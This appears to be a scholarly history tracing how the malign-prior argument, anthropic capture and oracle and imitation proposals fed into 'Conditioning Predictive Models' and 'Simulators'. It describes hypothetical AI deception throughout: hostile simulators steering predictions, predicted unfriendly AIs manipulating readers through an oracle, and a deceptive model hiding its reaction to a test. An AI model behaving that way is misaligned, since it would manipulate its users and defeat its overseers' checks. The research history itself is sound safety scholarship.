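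The guarantee on errors also limits the damage. Once the inhabitants' forecast proves false, their program no longer matches the data and loses all its weight. One reviewer of Xu's post concluded that, given enough data, such agents could not keep any influence in a world that a program can generate. But a single false forecast could lead people to do something irreversible. The guarantee also fails when the predictor's output affects the data, as in the bank run example. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an ideal agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions, and showed that a badly chosen programming language can make it behave very badly. Unlike a predictor that only observes, AIXI may never take the actions that would correct its mistakes.

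### Do trained networks resemble the universal prior?

If the argument depended on running every possible program, it would have no practical importance. Xu acknowledged this but noted that Christiano had applied roughly the same reasoning to neural networks, whose training also favours some explanations over others.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's post, thought the danger had little to do with Solomonoff induction in particular. In Kosoy's view, it requires only that a system prefer simple explanations, that its hypotheses be about its own observations, and that it reason well enough to work out what other civilisations would simulate. A theory of physics describes the whole universe, so it needs extra information to explain why the system sees one particular stream of data. The hypothesis that someone chose this stream to influence the system needs less of this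 information. A commenter was sceptical because people also reason about simulations and rarely act on them. Kosoy answered that the hypothesis is much more convincing to a powerful AI than to an ordinary person, whom nobody has much reason to target.

Treutlein argued in *Training goals for large language models* (2022) that language models may be less exposed to hostile influence. A hostile program gains its advantage by reproducing one stream of observations without describing the world around it. A language model has to continue any prompt, so a hostile hypothesis would have to describe much the same world as an honest one. But a model of human text already has to represent deceptive people with goals, so adding a hostile simulator might make the hypothesis only slightly more complex.

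Later work has not settled the matter. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agreed that the universal prior was not essential, because a capable reasoner might take seriously the possibility of being in a simulation whatever prior it started with. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from scepticism to taking the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction treats its data as coming from outside and does not model itself as running on a computer. Any actual predictor of our universe is part of it, and Wyeth thought an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake, though he still had many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's post expected the argument to fail once someone tried to make it mathematically precise.

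In their paper on imitation, Cohen and Hutter rejected the 2016 argument, but the UK AI Security Institute, in its research agenda, leaves open the more general question of which training methods and network designs favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour. The institute also notes a large gap between theoretical models of training and what engineers do. Until researchers narrow that gap, a proof about the universal prior would be weak evidence about a particular language model.

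### Anthropic capture in the 2023 paper

Hubinger and colleagues described two ways in which a predictor could come to believe it was in a simulation. It might consider this likely from the start, for instance because it expects a future hostile superintelligence to run many simulations of it to influence its predictions. Or its users might lead it to that belief by conditioning it on something improbable, such as a convenient result from a random number generator, which is unlikely in the ordinary world but easy for someone running a simulation to arrange.

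This undermines the random-number remedy for self-fulfilling predictions, just as a hostile AI would if it could rig the generator. The probability the model assigns to a simulation therefore also limits how unlikely a condition users can safely choose.

Whether any of this can happen depends on how the model represents the "camera" that its data come from. Suppose a simulation has exactly matched the recording from a bank's security camera until ten o'clock. A model that is predicting one physical device in the real bank will predict what that device records next, regardless of what the simulated camera shows. But a model that considers any process that could have produced the recording has to give some probability to the simulated camera, and therefore to whatever the simulators plan for one minute past ten. Hubinger and colleagues gave Solomonoff induction as an example of this second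 way of predicting.

Better prompts can't remove the problem, because any observation users supply could also occur in the simulation. A report that nobody has built a powerful AI makes it less likely that the predicted world contains a hostile one, but simulators could write the same report. Training only on older text doesn't help either, because a simulation could contain old text as easily as new. Users can choose the most probable conditions available, but this gives them less control over what the model predicts.

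The team considered two reasons for hope. The first was that a model might never learn to represent the possibility of a simulation, because training doesn't require it. But a model that searched very generally for explanations of its data would find this one too. The second was that a model might consider the possibility and refuse on principle to be influenced, as some people refuse to give in to blackmail. But that would make it more like an agent, which the approach was meant to avoid. The team concluded that developers would probably need to inspect the model's internal workings to be confident that the problem was solved.

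An appendix to the paper suggests a test for models that might have goals. The tester tells the model that someone will later simulate it being asked this exact question, and that the simulators will reward a bad answer with something the model cares about. A model that answered badly would be acting for the benefit of its simulated copy. But passing would not prove much, since a deceptive model could hide its reaction.

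### How did the idea reach Hubinger's team?

The paper's bibliography lists an introduction to Solomonoff induction by Alex Altair from 2012, but neither Christiano's 2016 post nor Xu's restatement. It thanks Christiano for conversations without saying what they were about. On this evidence alone, the team could have worked out the problem again, since the idea that the world might be a simulation is widely known. Earlier posts by members of the team and their collaborators make that very unlikely:

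- July 2018: Vladimir Mikulik publishes a clarification of Christiano's argument, which appears in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject. The next year, Mikulik and Hubinger are among the five authors of the paper on inner alignment.
- 2019: Hubinger publishes "Are minimal circuits deceptive?", which LessWrong includes in the same list.
- October 2020: Xu's restatement credits Christiano with the argument and discusses Hubinger's point about fast programs.
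- 2021: Xu and Hubinger write two posts together. The 2023 paper cites both.
- July 2022: Treutlein, with Hubinger as mentor, applies the worry to language models in *Training goals for large language models*.
- September 2022: *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) assumes that the model can't consider being in a simulation, "to avoid concerns from simulated consequentialists". "Consequentialists" is Christiano's word for the inhabitants.

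Treutlein's post is the most important connection. It compares the problem to known issues with the Solomonoff prior and describes a model that treats its text as coming from a hostile simulator "who might choose to change the distribution at some point". The 2023 paper's example is the prediction "and then the world is suddenly altered by the agents who run the simulation", and the paper cites Treutlein's post elsewhere. Both 2022 posts link to Xu's restatement, which links to Christiano's original. The team therefore inherited the central idea, at least through Xu and Treutlein. It is less clear whether anyone also took it directly from Christiano's post or from a conversation with him.

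In Christiano's version of the idea, hostile agents gain influence because a short program can describe their universe. Hubinger and colleagues later shifted the emphasis toward how many simulations a future AI might run and how an improbable prompt could arouse suspicion. The name "anthropic capture" came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which used it for a possible benefit, that an AI might behave well because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the simulators would reward it.

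The distinction between kinds of camera is harder to trace. Christiano's 2016 example also used a camera, but the 2023 paper's camera came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano co-wrote. Kosoy's review had already made much the same point as the distinction by attributing the problem to hypotheses that refer directly to a system's observations. The team may have known the review, but anyone who combined the vault camera with Xu's argument could have reached the same conclusion.

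*Simulators* does not seem to raise the problem. In its opening illustration, a simulacrum discovers that it is in a simulation, but the simulacrum is a character in the text, not the model that predicts the text. Several sets of regularities can fit the same training data. Christiano's inhabitants would exploit this ambiguity, but janus treated it only as a limit on what a model can learn. Treutlein had published on the danger two months before *Simulators* appeared and had commented on a draft of it, so janus may well have known the argument and left it out.

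## What do citations, acknowledgements and the authors' own accounts show?

The reference list of *Conditioning Predictive Models* includes neither Christiano's 2016 argument nor Xu's restatement of it, although the team's earlier posts link to Xu. Other ideas in the paper also have a longer history than its references suggest, and part of that history is recorded in its acknowledgements, its authors' earlier writing and old forum discussions.

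### What the 2023 paper cites

Hubinger and colleagues list 59 references, of which 45 date from 2021 or later, eleven from 2017 to 2020, and three from before 2017. Those three are Altair's introduction to Solomonoff induction (2012), a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that modify themselves (2013), and Taylor's paper on the quantilizer (2016). None of them proposes an oracle or an imitator, though Taylor suggested that a quantilizer could learn from human behaviour. The list omits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2012 analysis of oracles, and all of Christiano's posts on mimicry.

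The earlier writers are cited, but for their later work. Christiano wrote or co-wrote four of the listed works, the earliest from 2017. Three titles contain the word "oracle": Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper, Dai's 2019 post and the team's own *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Citing the most recent version of an idea is reasonable, but it makes the idea look newer than it is.

Twenty-six of the paper's 59 references (44%) share at least one of its five authors. The list therefore mostly records the work that led the team to the paper. Another three references are by janus, and only three of the 59 date from before 2017.

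The team used two of janus's texts for central points. One of their two reasons for thinking their approach could work was that janus's prediction orthogonality thesis "seems basically right". They also took from janus the phrase "multiverse generators" to describe what conditioning does to a language model. They added that these multiverses exist only in the model's beliefs and are unrelated to the branching worlds of quantum physics.

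"Conditioning Predictive Models" does not adopt "simulator" as its general term. It lists "a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans" as one thing a language model might be, separate from a predictive model of the world. It also rejects "generative model", the term in the titles of the 2022 posts that preceded it, because "predictive model" makes clearer that the model's probabilities are about observations of the world.

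*Simulators*, though a forum post, names the older proposals more openly than the later paper by Hubinger's team. Janus attributes the idea of an oracle to Bostrom and the word "mimicry" to Christiano, and quotes a 1995 article on behavioural cloning. One likely reason is that janus was arguing that these categories did not fit GPT, which is hard to do without naming them. Hubinger's team was developing a proposal and mainly cited the works it built on.

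### Personal contact and the 2019 contest

Hubinger began the 2023 research at MIRI, where Yudkowsky, Taylor and Demski had worked on related problems. The paper's acknowledgements list 22 people, including Christiano and Demski. The table shows the main links between the earlier and later work.

| Researcher | Link to Hubinger | Link to janus |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Criticised Hubinger's contest entry in 2019; gave feedback in 2020 | Janus discusses Christiano's idea of mimicry |
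| Abram Demski | Gave feedback in 2020 | Janus named Demski's Predict-O-Matic in an early outline |
| Stuart Armstrong | Ran the 2019 contest; co-wrote a paper the team cites | No acknowledgement in *Simulators* |
| Johannes Treutlein | Co-wrote the 2023 paper | Commented on drafts of *Simulators* |
| Adam Shimi | Co-wrote a 2021 post with Hubinger | Commented on drafts of *Simulators* |

Hubinger's best-documented contact with the oracle literature is the contest Armstrong announced in *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. Hubinger proposed using a counterfactual oracle to imitate a person who could consult it, but said the scheme "doesn't actually work" because nothing guaranteed inner alignment. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), Christiano received $50 for a critique of the idea of "evhub", Hubinger's username on the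 forum. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the best questions to a counterfactual oracle.

One of Dai's entries closely resembles the main plan of the 2023 paper. Dai suggested asking the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum during some future period, assuming that nobody saw its answer. If the answer was erased, an automatic system would later compare the predicted posts with those that readers had rated highest. Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably and would be safe, because people would see only posts like those they would have written themselves.

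A reader immediately asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. This possibility became the main concern of the 2023 paper. The suggested remedy was to predict posts on a more secure forum, such as a safety research team's private one.

Another participant generalised the problem. If a hostile AI arises in the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, the oracle may predict that AI's messages and so deliver them to people in the present. If people use oracles repeatedly, one prediction can contain another, and the messages can travel back through decades. The participant concluded, "The more UFAI [unfriendly AI] risk grows, the less you should use oracles". Commenters replied that the problem also affected imitation and Christiano's counterfactual oversight, and suggested asking only about the near future. The 2023 paper likewise found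 that its approach works worst when hostile AIs are likely, and considered asking only about the next few months.

The plan, the main danger and one of the remedies had all appeared more than three years earlier in a discussion that Hubinger joined. Hubinger probably knew at least some of this, because Dai mentioned Hubinger's idea in another entry and the 2023 paper cites a post that Dai wrote soon afterwards. But the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing because the Alignment Forum was an obvious choice for people who published there. The 2023 team could also easily have noticed the danger independently, since a reader noticed it as soon as Dai proposed the plan.

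The main difference is that Dai's oracle would learn from real erasures, while the later plan uses a model trained on existing text. A July 2020 post, linked from the contest page, made that substitution within a year. It begins with Dai's entry and asks what could go wrong if "GPT-N", a future version of GPT, wrote an Alignment Forum post. One reply compares a possible failure to the problem with the universal prior, two years before Treutlein applied the same worry to language models.

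### From imitation to conditioning, 2020 to 2022

The 2023 paper cites no imitation proposal from before 2017, but it cites Hubinger's 2020 survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which explains one. The survey compares eleven ways to build a safe AI with machine learning, five of which use "amplification", a training method associated with Christiano. The version closest to imitation repeatedly trains a model to copy a person helped by the previous model. With unlimited training, the result would be Christiano's HCH.

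The survey is dated 29 May 2020, a day after OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3, so its ideas cannot have come from experience with that model. Hubinger expected that a system trained to imitate human language, along with images and video, could compete with other methods on tasks that mainly require thinking, but was less hopeful about physical skills such as fine motor control. The survey also suggested that an AI might learn to pursue goals without reinforcement learning, by imitating a person who already could.

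Hubinger argued in his 2020 survey that if humans did all the work in HCH and "we can control what those humans do", it should be possible to make the system safe. A model trained on the internet doesn't offer that control, so the 2023 paper had to rely on careful conditioning instead. The survey therefore documents a path from Christiano's early work to the 2023 paper that the citations don't show.

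A separate line of work began with people who used GPT-3 to write fiction. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described language models as "multiverse generators" and tested an interface that helps a writer explore several continuations of a story. They thought this description also applied to human imagination and to how people read and write fiction.

In the same year, janus published the essay "Language models are multiverse generators". According to *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, the essay compares a model to the laws that govern how a branching quantum universe develops. It also introduces Loom, a program for generating several continuations and choosing which to extend. The comparison with laws of physics became central to *Simulators*, which appeared at least a year later.

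The two lines met in a mentoring programme in 2022, when a participant mentored by Hubinger wrote *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*. The participant credits janus with the strategy the post analyses and thanks janus for mentoring at an earlier research camp. The post describes a generative model as returning worlds that satisfy a condition, weighted by the probability the model assigns them. This is essentially the 2023 paper's account of conditioning.

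The 2023 paper doesn't cite this post, so its reference list understates janus's part in the plan. The acknowledgement is strong evidence because it is specific and someone working directly with Hubinger wrote it before the paper came out. Hubinger and Treutlein also influenced *Simulators* by giving feedback on drafts.

Jermyn and other members of the project published their own posts during 2022. In one, Jermyn argued that a prompt can impose only a limited range of conditions, whereas fine-tuning could in principle impose any condition. Jermyn added that nobody understood how conditions imposed by fine-tuning would generalise. The 2023 paper kept this broad meaning of "conditioning".

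In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger considered when the approach would be worth its risks. They argued that a project that can fail in several independent ways should shift risk from the likelier failures to the less likely ones. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of running out of time and a 5% chance that a predicted AI manipulates people. The project then succeeds 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95). If using the predictor changes the risks to 45% and 10%, the project succeeds 49.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.9), even though manipulation is twice as likely. They considered the current risk of manipulation very low, which made this kind of exchange attractive.

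### How janus explained the origin of "simulators"

Janus said the word "simulator" came from using GPT-3 rather than from reading. Janus wrote that *Simulators* may give the impression of a long search for the right term, but that after hours of using GPT-3 "the word fell naturally out of my generative model", because janus was "obviously running simulations". The arguments for the word came later. This account is fairly good evidence because it is in the original post, which predates any dispute about priority.

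*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, a later retrospective that introduces a printed collection of janus's essays, supports this. Its author lived in the same shared house as janus in the summer of 2023. It reports that janus was an amateur optics researcher until a school friend introduced them to GPT-3 in 2020. According to the preface, janus then spent hundreds of hours with the model, at first through the text game AI Dungeon, and developed the theories from that experience. The account is second-hand and admiring, but it suggests that janus's optics research was another source for the comparisons with physics.

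Other heavy users of GPT-3 came to similar conclusions. Janus reported having complained repeatedly, as had Gwern and nostalgebraist, about researchers who treated GPT as a machine for answering questions. Nostalgebraist at first thought the claims in *Simulators* were obvious to anyone who had worked with such models, and only later came to find the new vocabulary valuable. This agreement makes it more plausible that the view came from observing GPT-3, although the three writers also knew one another's work.

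In *Simulators*, Janus credited the philosopher David Chalmers when treating agency as a property of simulacra. The essay quotes Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release that GPT-3 was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He suggested assessing the systems that GPT drives, rather than GPT itself, for agency and consciousness. The most distinctive idea in *Simulators* therefore has an acknowledged source outside the oracle and imitation proposals.

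Janus also said that earlier safety concepts, including inner alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), were "active in the vocabulary of my thoughts". Other important words in janus's thinking came from outside the safety literature. That literature therefore influenced how janus described GPT, even if the central picture came from using GPT.

### What the early outline adds

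An early outline of *Simulators* shows which older ideas janus had in mind while planning the post. It dates from after June 2021, since it discusses the Decision Transformer. In it, janus rejects the categories of agent, oracle and tool AI for much the same reasons as in the published post, and calls behaviour cloning "technically true" but too narrow. Janus also writes that GPT is not a Predict-O-Matic, because its predictions don't change the data it learns from, though they might if developers let a model choose its own training data.

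The older proposals were thus part of janus's plan from an early stage. The mention of the Predict-O-Matic shows that janus also knew about the 2019 debate over self-fulfilling predictions. In the published post, janus doesn't use the name and only asks whether powerful models will predict self-fulfilling prophecies.

Janus had GPT-3 expand the outline into prose and pasted some of the results into the published post. GPT-3 apparently wrote the passage that begins the case against calling GPT an oracle, including the remark that a "classical oracle" should strive for true answers. It also completed the post's short definition of a simulator when janus tested whether the name conveyed the right meaning.

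GPT-3 was trained on a large amount of web text, so it could have supplied wording from older discussions that janus had never read. This makes it harder to trace influence by comparing phrases. In the passage on oracles, however, janus's outline already contained the main argument, and GPT-3 mainly supplied the wording.

### Had nobody discussed the idea before GPT?

*Simulators* makes a stronger claim, that Janus knew of no explicit discussion before GPT of the limit of language modelling, meaning what would happen if a model kept getting better at predicting text. The one exception was an agreement among Wikipedia editors that understanding language would require general intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote a popular 2015 tutorial on generating text with neural networks, told Janus that he had not thought about this limit at the time.

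A commenter pointed out the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Janus had known it only for its famous passage on an "intelligence explosion", but agreed that its discussion of probabilistic language models was exactly what they had been looking for. Janus added that most safety researchers they had asked didn't know of any earlier work either.

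Research on text compression is a clearer counterexample. A good predictor can compress text by giving likely words short codes. A word with probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is the log loss in different units. In the earlier patient example, the accurate model would use about 1.5 bits on average for the next word, and the overconfident one about 2.0.

In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that compressing text as well as possible is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A machine that knew the probability of every possible text could work out how likely a person would be to give any particular reply:

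P(reply | conversation) = P(conversation followed by reply) / P(conversation)

It could then draw a reply from those probabilities, as a language model does. In 2006, Marcus Hutter began offering a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that better compression requires more intelligence. So people had discussed the limit of text prediction well before GPT, but they were mainly proposing a test of intelligence and did not work out what such a system would mean for AI safety.

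The early imitation proposals came close to the later frameworks. Christiano had considered how to use something like a language model safely, but he assumed that such a model existed.

Janus's claim about what followed GPT-2 holds up better. The earliest serious discussion janus knew of was *Implications of GPT-2*, a very short 2019 post by the pseudonymous Gurkenglas. That summer, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes also asked whether a system trained by self-supervised learning, in which it learns by predicting parts of its data, might make manipulative predictions. Byrnes's posts show that janus's list was incomplete, but they came after GPT-2 and don't contradict the claim about earlier work.

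Gurkenglas also anticipated part of janus's argument. A commenter on the post worried that a capable model might choose an output that would lead people to run it many more times under conditions where it could score perfectly. Gurkenglas replied that training rewards only the accuracy of the immediate prediction, so it would not teach the model to seek future runs. Janus made nearly the same point in 2022. Janus had read the post and quoted it in full, but could also have reached this conclusion from how pretraining works.

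The post's proposal came from the imitation literature. Gurkenglas suggested having a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, people could immediately use it to run Christiano's HCH, with the model standing in for many AI safety researchers.
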